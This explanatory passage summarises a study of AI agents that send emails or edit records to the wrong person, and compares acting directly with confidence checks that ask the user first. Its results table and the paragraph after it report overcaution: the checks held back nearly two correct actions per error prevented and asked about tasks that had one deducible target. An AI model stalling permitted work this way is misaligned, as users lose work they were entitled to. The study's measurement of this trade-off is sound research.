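Confusing two people is more serious when a model can act. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, June 2026) studies agents that send emails, reschedule meetings and edit records. An agent told to "email Alex about the launch" may correctly choose the email tool but write to the wrong Alex. This is a failure to link a name to the right person or object. It resembles the possible confusion of the two Battles more than it resembles swapping an attribute between two people whom a model keeps apart.

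Babu and Indukuri ran 60 office tasks with five models and six methods. The agents never chose the wrong tool, but with the four methods that required them to act, they chose the wrong target in 24% to 26% of runs. Giving the agents a list of candidates did not reduce these errors.

The two other methods added a check before each action. In outline, the agent scores how well each candidate fits the request. It acts only if the best score is high enough and far enough ahead of the second best, and otherwise asks the user. Suppose it requires a score of 0.7 and a lead of 0.1. If one Alex scores 0.85 and another 0.80, the agent asks which one the user means. The experiment prompted the models to make such comparisons and did not use a separately trained scoring system.

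| Method | Wrong target | Task completed | Completed, or rightly asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 26% | 74% | 74% |
| Act only if confident | 0% | 32% | 40% |
| Confirm the target and record the evidence | 0% | 26% | 34% |

The checks removed every wrong-target action, but for each one they prevented, they also held back nearly two actions that the direct method would have completed correctly. Babu and Indukuri report no unnecessary questions, but they counted only questions about tasks with a single plausible target. Many of the other tasks also had one correct target, which the agent could have worked out from the available information.

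The 26% also overstates how often a normal agent would make such errors. Judging by the scores, about 5 of the 60 tasks had no single correct target, so the only safe response was to ask. The direct method did not allow questions, so it always erred on those tasks, which account for about a third of its wrong-target actions. Most of the others involved dates and calendar events. When people or objects shared a name, the direct method chose wrongly in 20% of runs.

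Checks should be stricter when a mistake could do more damage. Babu and Indukuri suggest that when an agent is only looking something up, it could show the user several candidates instead of stopping to ask. Deleting a file or emailing a customer justifies more caution, because the user may not be able to undo it.
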